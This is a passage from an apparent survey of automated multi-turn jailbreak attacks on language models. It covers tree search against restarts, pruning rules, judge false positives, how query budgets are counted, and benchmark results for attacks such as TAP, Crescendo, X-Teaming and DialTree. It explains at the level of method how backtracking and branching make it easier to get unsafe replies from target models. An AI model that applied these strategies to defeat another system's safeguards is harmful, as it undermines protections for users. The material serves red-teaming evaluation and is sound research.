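A search method needs a new set of queries for every goal, while a trained attacker makes most of its queries during training. If training takes T queries, the search uses s queries per goal, and the trained attacker uses q per goal, their total query counts are equal after T/(s − q) goals.

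DialTree's main run made ten passes over 500 goals, with up to 340 queries per goal in each pass, so T is at most 1.7 million. If TAP uses 40 queries per goal and DialTree uses 2.79, that maximum puts the break-even point at about 46,000 goals. The real break-even point is lower because successes and pruning end many branches early, but it is still likely to be far above the 200 goals in the test.

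But these queries don't all cost the same. Guo and colleagues trained against a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, on their own hardware (eight A100 GPUs), while a tester pays for every query to a commercial model and may run into usage limits. Llama 3.2 1B wasn't one of the 12 test targets, so training used no queries to any of them. If only queries to the model under test count, DialTree needs fewer from the first goal. DialTree's attacker is also cheap to run because it needs no paid interface, while five attempts per goal with X-Teaming cost about $80 per target, not counting the target's own replies.

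This argument depends on the attacker transferring from a small practice model to the real target. DialTree's attacker did transfer, at least to models from 2024 and 2025. According to Feng and colleagues, attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B cannot break newer models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. The team therefore trained a separate attacker against each new target.

| Target | Best untrained attacker | SEMA-Auto, trained on the target |
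|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3% | 38.4% |

Training clearly helped, but a tester has to repeat it for every new target, and the queries now go to the expensive model. A run as large as DialTree's would need up to 1.7 million queries. Red-TTT goes further and trains its attacker during the attack. Training against the target also doesn't guarantee a good attacker. Feng and colleagues trained TRACE, another attacker that reads replies, directly against GPT-6 Astra, and it succeeded on only 3.8% of HarmBench goals. The untrained attackers in their comparison didn't include TAP or any other tree search, so it is unclear whether a search with the same number of queries would have done better.

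Published success rates usually leave out what the attacker used in training. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares attacks under equal query budgets, is stricter with AutoDAN-Turbo. That attack builds a library of strategies before the test, and *Fair ASR* counts the target's replies during this warm-up toward the attack's budget.

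## When does pruning discard the wrong branches?

An attacker that drops a conversation after two turns is predicting that later turns would not have led to a failure. The prediction rests on an imperfect score or no score, and if it is wrong, the search misses a real failure. A judge can also overrate a harmless reply, which makes the search keep a worthless branch or report a failure that never happened.

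### Five ways to drop a branch

| Rule | Basis for the prediction | Examples | Branches it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance filter | The attacker's latest message | TAP, DialTree | Indirect approaches to the goal |
| Score threshold | What the branch has achieved so far | Tempest (in the paper's text), RedTreez | Slow starters |
| Top-K selection | Rank among the current branches | TAP, Tempest | Slow starters with fast rivals |
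| Random subsampling | None | DialTree, one version of Jao and Lampinen's search | Good and bad branches alike |
| Visit counts | Rewards from earlier visits | The LLaVAShield search | Branches with an unlucky first visit |

The right pruning rule depends on whether the tree contains single prompts or conversations. TAP can safely filter out the question about how the museum chooses its riddles, because a TAP prompt has no next turn. In a conversation, the same question could be a good opening.

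A score threshold applies to each branch separately, so it can remove every branch and end the search with queries left over if the target refuses everything. Top-K selection always keeps K branches, but it can drop a promising one because others scored higher that turn. A search guided by visit counts deletes no branches, but it stops choosing those with poor records, and the exploration bonus determines whether it returns to them.

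### How often does a good branch survive?

Suppose one conversation in the tree would lead to a failure, and it has a 90% chance of surviving each round of pruning. Its chance of surviving five rounds is 0.9^5, or 59%, and its chance of surviving ten rounds (TAP's maximum depth) is 35%. To have a 90% chance of surviving five rounds, it would need a 97.9% chance in each.

Keeping spare branches makes it more likely that at least one survives pruning. If three such conversations survived or were pruned independently, at least one would last five rounds 93% of the time. But sibling branches share most of their history and often much of their score, so a single pruning step can remove all of them.

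Even 0.9 may be optimistic, because early turns predict the outcome poorly. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained simple classifiers to tell successful conversations from failed ones. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The classifiers initially reached an AUROC of 0.991, but they were mostly detecting conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to six, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, which looks for harmful content, scored 0.49 on the first four turns, no better than chance.

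If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.61 means that keeping the higher-scoring half of these conversations would preserve about 62% of the eventual successes, compared with 50% for a random half. Keeping the highest-scoring third, as Tempest does with three messages per branch, would preserve about 45%, compared with 33% for a random third.

These results are only a rough guide to tree search, because the classifiers used how far and in which direction the conversation's wording moved rather than a judge's score, and all the attacks were Crescendo. The six-turn sample also contains only slow conversations. About 88% of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks had succeeded by turn five, which left about 640 in the sample.

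### Harmless openings get the lowest scores

In the museum example, one conversation might start with riddles, move on to the rules of hot-and-cold and get the answer at turn five. Its first four replies reveal nothing and score 0. Another conversation gets a vague hint every turn, scoring 2 each time, but never gets any further. Under Tempest's running sum, the second conversation is 8 points ahead after turn four. The search tries three messages per branch and keeps up to five branches, so it keeps all three openings at turn one. At turn two it has nine candidates for five places and could prune the conversation that would have reached the answer.

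The running sum also penalizes a conversation for a slow start long afterwards. If the better conversation scores 0, 0 and then 5, its total is still below the competing conversation's 6, even though its latest reply revealed much more. The score threshold in *Tempest* could remove it even without a competing conversation.

Many real attacks follow this pattern. In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) scored every reply in a set of attacks and found that in the successful ones, harmfulness rose sharply only at the final turn. How close the reply was in meaning to the goal was a better early signal, because it rose steadily in successful attacks but not in failed ones.

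A moderate early score can still be a good sign. When Xiong and colleagues inserted extra prompts into existing conversations, moderately harmful prompts improved the final result, while the most harmful ones triggered refusals and made it much worse. This gives some support to Tempest's preference for partial compliance, but a score of 0 early in a conversation is a poor predictor of its outcome.

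Whether to prune a refused branch depends on the target model. In *Not All Turns Matter*, five-turn attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while those on GPT-OSS 20B rarely did. Dropping every refused branch would therefore miss real failures on Qwen2.5 7B but mostly save queries on GPT-OSS 20B.

The harm from short-sighted pruning depends on how many failures come late. DialTree's attacker got a reply with the top harmfulness score in 26.1% of dialogues at the first turn and in 60% at the fourth. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three of the four successful attacks worked in the first round, though the experiment had only 15 conversations. Short-sighted pruning does little harm when targets fail immediately. It does the most harm when failures develop slowly, and finding those failures is the main reason to search whole conversations.

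### Wider searches produce more false successes

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as failures, and its errors are independent, a search that scores 50 harmless replies has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false success. The table shows how this would affect the ASR of a target that really fails on 20% of goals, if every search on the other 80% uses its full budget.

| Replies scored per goal | Chance of a false success | Measured ASR |
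|---|---|---|
| 5 (one conversation) | 4.9% | 23.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| 258 (a full search with Young's settings) | 92.5% | 94.0% |

A wide search could therefore appear twice as successful as a single conversation without finding any more real failures. Independent restarts that score as many replies have the same problem.

Real judges don't err this evenly. The evaluator in the original TAP experiments had a false positive rate of 13%. If its errors were independent, 66 queries would almost guarantee a false success, but TAP averaged 66 queries on Llama 2 and succeeded on only 4% of goals. Flat refusals are easy to judge, so most errors probably come from borderline replies. The 39.5% is therefore too high for a target that simply refuses. But pruning by score keeps the branches with the highest-scoring replies, which on a harmless target are the borderline ones, so the search may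 increasingly favor replies that the judge gets wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the problem with human labels, though only for single-message attacks. It collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge had rated harmful, and human labellers agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups.) One attack, a version of best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. This correction is crude, because a goal with several flagged replies may still include one that is really harmful.

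There is less evidence from conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared Llama Guard's judgments of multi-turn attacks on five models with human judgments. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.12 on Qwen3 8B to 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B, so a judge that is reliable on one target can be nearly useless on another. Llama Guard also marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

Longer conversations may also be harder to judge. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested whether six models could infer an attack's hidden objective from its transcript. Their accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower with five or six user messages than with one or two. A judge in a tree search is usually given the goal, so longer conversations should reduce its accuracy less.

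*ATTCK-R* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a false alarm midway through a conversation only misleads the attacker and that about 95% of its reported successes are real. This estimate assumes a 5% chance that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation, applied once per attack. If the 5% applies to each reply instead, an attack of 4.5 turns has about a 21% chance of at least one such error. The estimate also omits how often the target truly fails, which affects the share of reported successes that are real.

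Many searches stop at the first flagged reply, so a reply wrongly flagged at turn two ends the search before it reaches a real failure at turn four.

### When the survivors are near-copies

After pruning, all five conversations in a beam may pursue the same idea. With three openings and three continuations of each, Tempest keeps five of nine conversations at turn two, so at least two openings survive. At turn three, all five survivors can come from the same opening. If that opening never leads to a successful attack, the rest of the search is wasted.

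Surviving branches can come to share an opening even when the search doesn't use scores. In the version of Jao and Lampinen's search that chose survivors at random, four branches had two continuations each. Each survivor had one sibling among the other seven candidates, so two survivors had a 1 in 7 chance of sharing a parent. Over the eleven steps back from turn twelve to turn one, the chance that two final survivors always had separate ancestors is (6/7)^11, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases, they share an opening. Ranking by a running sum probably narrows the beam faster, because siblings have the same earlier points and tend to be kept or discarded together.

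Two conversations that share an opening can still diverge in later turns. But Tempest gives every branch the same pool of clues and successful tactics, which could make even unrelated branches more alike. *Tempest* does not report how varied its final conversations were.

The best measurements of variety come from DialTree's training trees. Variety and the trained attacker's success rate both rose as branches per state increased from one to four. Variety fell at eight branches, which Guo and colleagues attribute to messages with similar meanings. DialTree doesn't prune by score, so the results don't show how much variety pruning by score removes.

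### Remedies and their costs

Look-ahead addresses short-sighted scoring most directly, by having the attacker continue every new branch for one more turn and score the result before pruning. If the attacker tries three messages per branch and keeps up to five branches after each turn, the first four turns produce 3 + 9 + 15 + 15 = 42 new branches. Look-ahead adds one query for each of these, so a five-turn search would take up to 99 target queries instead of 57, and it would still miss any failure more than one turn away. MUSE does something similar when it adds the original goal after each turn, but Yan and colleagues did not test the search without that step.

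A learned prediction takes less compute once someone has collected the training data. Jao and Lampinen tested learned predictions in red-teaming, and their probes beat random selection. They did not compare the probes with ranking branches by current score, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse that short-sighted ranking is.

Similarity to the goal is another possible score, and computing it takes no extra queries to the target. Xiong and colleagues tested it as a reward for training an attacker. When only the final reply was rewarded, the attacker averaged 65.4% on Gemma 2 9B. Adding a reward for rising similarity increased the average to 70.4%. Adding instead a reward that favored harmful replies but gave nothing for refusals increased it to 75.5%, and adding both increased it to 77.8%. They did not use either signal for pruning, where similarity alone could be misleading because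 a refusal to reveal the riddle's answer is also about that answer.

To preserve variety, the search can limit how many surviving branches come from one opening. With three openings and five places, a limit of two per opening keeps all three openings in the search to the end. This adds no queries, but it gives some places to branches from weak openings instead of better-scoring ones. Reserving one place for a randomly chosen branch preserves much less variety, because from turn three on, each of the eleven branches outside the top four would have only a 9% chance of getting it.

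PCAP tested a form of quota by keeping separate beams for each persona, but only on single messages, and the strategy descriptions accounted for most of its gain. Restarts may also provide enough variety. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of the message writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming. Crescendo's followed one fixed strategy at a high temperature, while X-Teaming's took a new strategy from a prepared list each time. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates.

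Catching false successes requires a second judge. It can use more compute per reply because it only reads the replies that the first judge flags. *SoK* (2026) found that a judge built from several cooperating model calls matched human labels best, while Llama Guard used one-eighteenth as many tokens and ran 47 times faster. Suppose Llama Guard uses one unit of tokens per reply, scores 50 replies and flags one. Checking that reply with the better judge raises the total from 50 units to 68, whereas using the better judge for all 50 replies would take 900.

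How much a second judge helps depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. If it accepts 10% of the first judge's false alarms, the chance of a false success in 50 replies falls from 39.5% to 4.9%. If it accepts half of them, the chance is still 22%. *SoK* reports that combining judges reduces errors, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often agreed on the wrong answer and that averaging their scores didn't fix this. The second finding is more relevant here because the judges in that study saw only replies that another judge had already flagged, as a second judge would.

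Several red-teaming studies, including Young's replication of Tempest and the three-judge comparison by Zhang and colleagues, have checked successes with another judge. A check after the search removes false successes from the results, but it can't recover the queries the search would have made if it hadn't stopped. It is better to run the second judge during the search and continue whenever it rejects a success.

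*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. If only 22% of flagged replies are real failures, and the errors are independent, a tester needs ten flagged replies per goal for a 92% chance that at least one is real. Collecting ten can take many more queries to the target. Having a person read the flagged replies is often cheaper, because a test with 100 goals that stops at the first flagged reply for each goal produces at most 100 replies to read.

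## How should query budgets be counted and matched?

Target queries are the usual unit of budget because a tester can count them without seeing inside the target, and commercial providers charge for each one. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, add that each query gives the company running the target another chance to notice the attack and intervene. But a search also uses attacker generations, judge calls, tokens and time, and two searches with the same number of target queries can differ widely in all of these.

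### What a search consumes

In a simple search, each target query comes with one attacker call and one judge call. TAP makes more attacker calls than target queries because it deletes off-topic prompts before sending them. If its filter removes two-thirds of the prompts, the attacker writes three for every target query.

GOAT saves model calls by having no judge during the conversation. Pavlova and colleagues say it makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. Both attacks could send the target at most five messages per conversation, so their budgets were equal in target queries, but Crescendo's allowed three times as many model calls. But without a judge, GOAT can't stop early, so it plays all five turns even if the target fails on the first.

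Calls also differ in size. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, convert every call into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens (words or pieces of words). In their experiments, the target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, and the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. If the target and the judge both have eight billion parameters, a 250-token reply takes about 4 trillion operations and judging it takes about 32 trillion. Judge calls, which many papers leave out, can therefore be most of the cost. (Some of the paper's reported totals are too low for judge inputs this long, so the real ratio may be smaller.)

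Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because running time depends on the hardware and on how many calls run together. Their results also show that step counts can miss large differences in computation. On a version of Tulu 3 8B without safety training, three attacks succeeded on every goal within ten steps. Reaching a 50% success rate took 59.3 trillion FLOPs with GCG, which tests 128 candidates per step, and 9.2 trillion with a set of fixed templates. Testers can't calculate FLOPs for most commercial models, whose developers don't publish parameter counts, but can still count tokens.

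Tokens add up quickly in long conversations because the tester resends the history with every message. If each message has m tokens and each reply has r, the target reads

mT + (m + r) × T(T − 1)/2

tokens over T turns. With 50-token messages and 250-token replies, that is 3,250 tokens for five turns, 14,000 for ten and 58,000 for twenty. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the reading, while the amount the target writes only doubles. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the price of long conversations but not the number of tokens.

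Time depends on how many queries the tester can send at once. The table compares three ways of using about 57 target queries, with the same message lengths for each. The beam search tries three messages per branch and keeps up to five branches.

| | Five-turn beam search | Eleven five-turn restarts | One long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target queries | 57 | 55 | 57 |
| Tokens the target reads | 46,000 | 36,000 | 482,000 |
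| Tokens the target writes | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Rounds of queries, one after another | 5 | 5 | 57 |

The beam search processes more input tokens than the restarts because most of its queries come late in a conversation, when the history is longest. MCTS is slower than either because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) draws the same distinction between single-message attacks, noting that PAIR's short chains can run in parallel while attacks that adjust a suffix need many sequential iterations.

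### Caps and averages

A budget cap is the most queries a search may use on one goal. The average number it actually uses can be calculated in several ways. Suppose an attack with a cap of 50 target queries succeeds on 60 of 100 goals, after 10 queries on average, and uses all 50 on each of the other 40. The average is 10 queries over the successes and 26 over all goals. Dividing all 2,600 queries by the 60 successes gives about 43 queries per success.

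Papers don't always make clear which figure they mean. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports calls "per successful jailbreak", which could be either the 10 or the 43 in this example. It says its counts include attacker calls but not judge calls, and it reports 26.4 calls for TAP, 35.3 for PAIR, 9.5 for X-Teaming and 7.9 for its own attack. It compares the 7.9 with the 40 to 50 queries reported for Tempest and concludes that its attack needs about a fifth as many. The two numbers come from different experiments that count queries differently, so that ratio is very rough.

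Menon and Cheng try to combine success and cost in one score. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of target queries after the first and N is the most allowed. A success on the first query scores 1, and one on the last query scores 0.8. They recommend reporting the average score next to the ordinary ASR, so that readers can see the size of the discount.

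The PAIR results show that a single score can reveal little about query use. PAIR's ASR on three small models was 17%, 31% and 60%, and its discounted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48.0%. Each discounted score is exactly 80% of the original, so every success was counted as if it had used the full budget, and the scores don't show when PAIR succeeded. A failure scores 0 whether it took two queries or twenty.

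A curve of success rate against budget avoids these problems. Ehghaghi and colleagues gradually raise the cap and plot success rate against average compute, including compute spent on failures. Tan and colleagues allowed their attack up to 90 target queries but made their main comparisons at 10. Cutting a long run short takes little compute, but it can disadvantage an attack designed for a larger budget. Their attack ran six lines in parallel, so 10 queries allowed fewer than two per line.

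### Ten endings from one beginning

Counting queries is harder when conversations share turns. Suppose a tester wants ten different fifth turns. Running ten separate five-turn conversations takes 10 × 5 = 50 target queries. If the tester instead holds one four-turn conversation, saves it and tries ten messages from there, the total is 4 + 10 = 14 queries.

A set of k conversations of T turns that share their first d turns takes d + k(T − d) queries instead of kT. The reduction is larger when the conversations branch later. Ten five-turn conversations that share only their first turn still take 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 queries, compared with 50 if they share none.

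Input tokens fall by less than queries do because the tester resends the opening with each of the ten messages. With the message lengths above, the target processes 14,500 input tokens instead of 32,500, a reduction of 55%, compared with 72% for queries.

However, the ten conversations are no longer independent. Suppose that after half of all four-turn openings with the riddle chatbot, any fifth message has a 20% chance of getting the answer, and after the other half, no fifth message works. Each restart then has a 10% chance of success, and ten restarts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten endings from one opening have only a 45% chance, because half the time the opening is useless and all ten fail. The best-of-N formula gives 65% in both cases, which is too high for endings that share an opening.

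The tester can use the saved queries to try more openings. Trying three openings with ten endings each takes 42 queries and has an 83% chance of at least one success. Branching therefore does better than not branching when the tester matches queries, but worse when the tester matches finished conversations.

That result depends on good openings being common. If only one opening in twenty is useful, but a fifth message then works 90% of the time, ten restarts have a 37% chance of success and three branched openings have a 14% chance. Trying more endings adds almost nothing here, since one or two are enough to show whether an opening works.

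### Equal budgets can still be unfair

Some comparisons don't match budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per goal and counted the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single reply from its final prompt. If each reply had a 1% chance of being a successful attack, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting the best reply to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during its search.

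They also found that the target's temperature changes how much extra queries help. At most settings, about 20% of single replies were failures. The chance of at least one failure in 49 replies rose with temperature, because more goals went from almost no chance of a failure to a small chance. Two attacks with the same query cap are therefore hard to compare if they ran the target at different temperatures.

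Matching the number of queries can also force a baseline into a poor configuration. *Not All Turns Matter* gave each multi-turn attack one conversation of up to five turns and configured the single-message attacks to use roughly the same number of target queries. PAIR therefore ran one chain of up to five steps instead of its usual 30 short ones, although it relies mostly on running many chains. A fair test at a small budget should first tune each attack for that budget.

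### Five attacks under two budgets

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured how the budget affects published attacks. They ran five multi-turn attacks (Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) and ActorBreaker, a later name for ActorAttack) on 159 HarmBench goals. All five used Qwen2.5 32B as the attacker and had up to five turns per conversation.

They count budgets in *interactions*. Each interaction covers one attacker message, the target's reply, the judge's verdict and the choice of the next move. In the generous setting, each attack used search settings based on its original paper and had up to 50 interactions per goal. In the strict setting, each attack had at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts.

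The table shows the results on GPT-5, first according to each attack's own judge and then counting only successes that three judges agreed on.

| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
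| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Reducing the budget from 50 interactions to 10 lowered CoA's success rate by 35 points and X-Teaming's by 25, and cut ActorBreaker's by more than half. On the other three targets (GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models), these attacks lost between 12 and 36 points. All three attacks are built to use a large budget. CoA repeatedly retries and backtracks, while X-Teaming and ActorBreaker start over with new plans (up to ten for X-Teaming and five for ActorBreaker in the 50-interaction setting). The 10-interaction setting also removed restarts, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered success rates more.

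Crescendo's success rate barely changed with the smaller budget. It fell by 3.2 points on Llama 3 8B and rose slightly on the other targets, by up to 5.0 points on GPT-4o. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attack, so the rise gives an idea of how much the rates vary by chance.

This stability is probably due in large part to the setup. The generous setting let Crescendo retry a refused turn ten times instead of three, but a conversation with few refusals would end after about five interactions under either cap. The setting also doesn't seem to have included restarts, which greatly raised Crescendo's success rate in the original experiments on GPT-4. The experiment shows that extra retries do little for Crescendo, but a larger budget could still help if it allowed restarts.

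The interaction count may also leave out some target queries. CoA decides whether to go back by comparing the target's reply with the one it gives without the earlier conversation, which takes an extra query. FITD first tests whether the target will answer its opening message. Zhang and colleagues note that this test bypasses their framework, and they removed it only for a later experiment.

### The judge changes the ranking too

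Requiring three judges to agree affected some attacks more than the budget did. With up to 50 interactions, FITD lost 59 to 69 points across the four targets, CoA lost 42 to 60, and Crescendo lost 5 to 9. On GPT-5, switching from the generous budget and each attack's own judge to the strict budget and three judges moved Crescendo from last place to second and FITD from second to last.

Zhang and colleagues adapted two of the judges, which give yes-or-no verdicts, from CoA and FITD. The third, which was the strictest, uses a five-point scale adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. On FITD's conversations, the success rate under CoA's judge was less than half the rate under FITD's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may score that attack too generously.

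The three-judge figures have their own bias, though, because some of the CoA and FITD searches may have stopped early on false successes. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

### What the extra interactions buy

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of an attack matter most. They ran Crescendo on GPT-4o with up to 20 interactions, replacing one part at a time with its equivalent from another attack. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the rules for rewriting a refused message or for choosing the next move had a more moderate effect.

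That ranking provides little evidence about tree search. None of the five attacks maintains several branches and prunes them, and the team replaced CoA's steps back to earlier turns with simple retries to make the parts interchangeable.

A later experiment also suggests that retry rules can matter a great deal. The team built CrescendoX from Crescendo's message writer and X-Teaming's rules for rewriting messages and choosing the next move. It beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 targets, all except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On Qwen 3.5 Flash, it succeeded on 65.4% of goals, compared with 28.3% for Crescendo, although both use the same message writer.

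Crescendo and CrescendoX had the same cap of 20 interactions, but they may have used very different numbers of them. Crescendo retries only after a refusal. CrescendoX follows X-Teaming's rule and moves on only when the judge's score beats the best so far, so it can use all four tries on every turn. Without the average number of interactions, it's impossible to tell how much of the 37-point gain came from better rules and how much from more queries.

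The benchmark's comparison of one fixed strategy with a list of strategies shows that the choice of method can depend on the size of the budget. The team ran each message writer up to 15 times, dropping each goal after its first success. Crescendo's writer, which used the fixed strategy and relied on randomness (a temperature of 1.2), reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming's writer, which worked through the list, took longer to catch up. A test with two or three runs would have favored Crescendo's writer, but by 15 runs there was little difference.

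The list made the opening messages more varied. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between first messages from different runs was 0.77 with the list and 0.81 without it, where 1 means identical in meaning. Averaged over all turns, similarity was almost the same, at 0.81 with the list and 0.82 without it. The conversations may become more alike as they approach the same goal, which would mean that different openings add less variety than they seem to.

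### Why turns don't measure effort

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a paper about defenses, has the clearest account of why different attacks need different units. It is unrelated to the attacker called TRACE that Feng and colleagues tested. Miah and colleagues trained a model to check the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before it answers. They wanted to know how much more effort each attack needs against a defended model than against an undefended one.

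Counting turns gives the number of queries for an attack that only moves forward, but undercounts them for one that backtracks. Suppose an attacker sends the riddle chatbot three messages, then redoes turns two and three twice before getting the answer. The successful conversation has three turns, but the attacker has sent seven messages. Against a stronger target, it might backtrack more often and still finish with a three-turn conversation.

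Miah and colleagues therefore chose a unit for each attack:

| Attack | Unit of effort | Limit per goal |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Turns, summed over three conversations | 21 |
| Crescendo | Turns, summed over three conversations | 30 |
| ActorAttack, FITD | Separate attempts | 3 |
| CoA | Search iterations | 10 in each of three parallel streams |

Effort per success is the average effort over all goals, including failures, divided by the success rate. The "Defense Robustness Index" is the effort per success against the defended model divided by the effort per success against the undefended one. The unit cancels out, so the index can compare several defenses against the same attack. Effort per success can't show whether CoA needs less effort than X-Teaming, because it is counted in iterations for CoA and in turns for X-Teaming.

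Even a carefully chosen unit can understate the number of queries used. An attempt with FITD normally has eight turns, but it can use up to 35 queries when the target refuses. A defense that caused more refusals could therefore quadruple the queries per attempt without changing the number of attempts.

The index is also unstable when successes are rare. Its highest value was 121.9, for an attack called ICON, which succeeded on 86.7% of goals against the undefended model and 1.7% against the defended one. The test had 120 goals, so 1.7% is two successes, and a third success would have lowered the index to about 81.

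### What a comparison should report

The best unit to match depends on what is scarce. For a tester who pays for access to a commercial model, that is usually target queries or tokens. For one who runs everything on local hardware, it is compute, including the attacker and the judge. Either way, a reader can only interpret the result if the paper gives:

- the unit, and any calls it leaves out, such as retries, extra checks on the target and queries used in training
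- the cap, the average use over all goals, and the number of searches that reached the cap
- the success rate at several budgets up to the cap
- the number of independent restarts, and how many turns the other conversations share
- the target's temperature, and the judges used during and after the search

Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack.

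Most of these figures can come from a single log that records, for every target query, the goal, the preceding conversation state, the number of tokens and the judge's score. With that log, another researcher could recalculate the success rate at any smaller cap or apply a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs they could get from earlier work weren't detailed enough.

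## Does branching beat independent restarts at the same budget?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent restarts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Tree search can beat that only if continuing from a saved state gives the attacker a better chance per query than starting again.

### A failure five steps away

Suppose the museum's riddle chatbot reveals the answer only after five steps in a fixed order, from agreeing to play a game to confirming the right guess. At each step, the attacker's message has a 30% chance of working. A failed message ruins the conversation unless the attacker returns to the point just before it.

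A restart that always plays five turns succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or 0.243%, so one success takes an average of 412 conversations, or 2,058 target queries. Many of those queries go to conversations that went wrong at the first message. An attacker that notices each miss and restarts immediately needs an average of (1 − 0.3^5) / (0.3^5 × 0.7), or about 586 queries.

An attacker that returns to the last good state after a miss keeps the steps it has completed. If an attack has five steps and each query has a 30% chance of completing the current one, each step takes about 3.3 queries on average, and all five take about 17. With a budget of 50 queries, this attacker succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for starting over after the first miss and 2.4% for ten full restarts.

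The advantage of going back over restarting grows quickly with the number of steps. Finding a failure L steps away takes L/0.3^L queries on average with full restarts and L/0.3 with going back. These are equal for one step, but full restarts take 3.3 times as many queries for two steps, 11 times as many for three and 123 times as many for five.

The attacker in this example saves only one conversation state at a time. It doesn't need a wide tree, because it always knows which state is good. Crescendo's retries after a refusal work similarly. Keeping several branches is useful when the attacker can't tell which ones are good.

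### What a noisy score costs

Now suppose the attacker uses a judge that is sometimes wrong about whether a message achieved the next step. The attacker keeps a message if this judge reports progress and rewrites it otherwise. After five accepted messages, a perfect judge checks whether the target really failed, and if it didn't, the attacker starts over. One wrongly accepted message ruins the conversation, but the imperfect judge is just as likely to accept the messages that follow.

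If the judge is right with probability s, whether or not the message made progress, it accepts a message with probability a = 0.3s + 0.7(1 − s). An accepted message is a real step with probability 0.3s/a. Going back one step at a time then takes (5/a) / (0.3s/a)^5 queries on average. Full restarts don't use the judge's progress reports, so they take 2,058 queries on average for any s.

| Judge's accuracy | Restart at the first apparent miss | Go back one step |
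|---|---|---|
| 100% | 586 | 17 |
| 90% | 1,051 | 47 |
| 80% | 2,010 | 131 |
| 70% | 4,166 | 381 |
| 60% | 9,599 | 1,185 |
| 50% | 25,514 | 4,115 |

Going back still works well with a fairly inaccurate judge. At 80% accuracy, it needs about one-sixteenth as many messages as full restarts, while abandoning conversations early saves almost nothing because the attacker throws away too many good ones. At 50% accuracy, the judge guesses at random, so the attacker discards half of its messages for no reason and going back takes twice as many messages as full restarts.

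Real scores may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. In the PSYCHOPASS experiments, classifiers given only the first two turns had an AUROC of 0.61. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to an accuracy of about 58%, and going back would take about 1,500 queries. The comparison is loose because those classifiers predicted the outcome of a whole conversation rather than the success of a single step.

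### When only the last message matters

At the other extreme, suppose each message to the chatbot has a 10% chance of getting the answer, whatever came before it. An attacker then needs ten messages on average, whether they are sent separately, in two conversations of five turns or as a tree.

Comparing a tree only with long restarts can exaggerate the benefit of branching. Suppose the attacker always plays four harmless turns before asking for the answer, and the request has a 10% chance of succeeding with or without them. Restarts take 50 queries on average, because each attempt uses five. A tree that plays the opening once and then tries different fifth messages takes an average of 14, which makes it look better by a factor of 3.6. But asking directly, without the opening, would take only ten queries on average. A fair comparison should therefore include short restarts as well as long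 ones.

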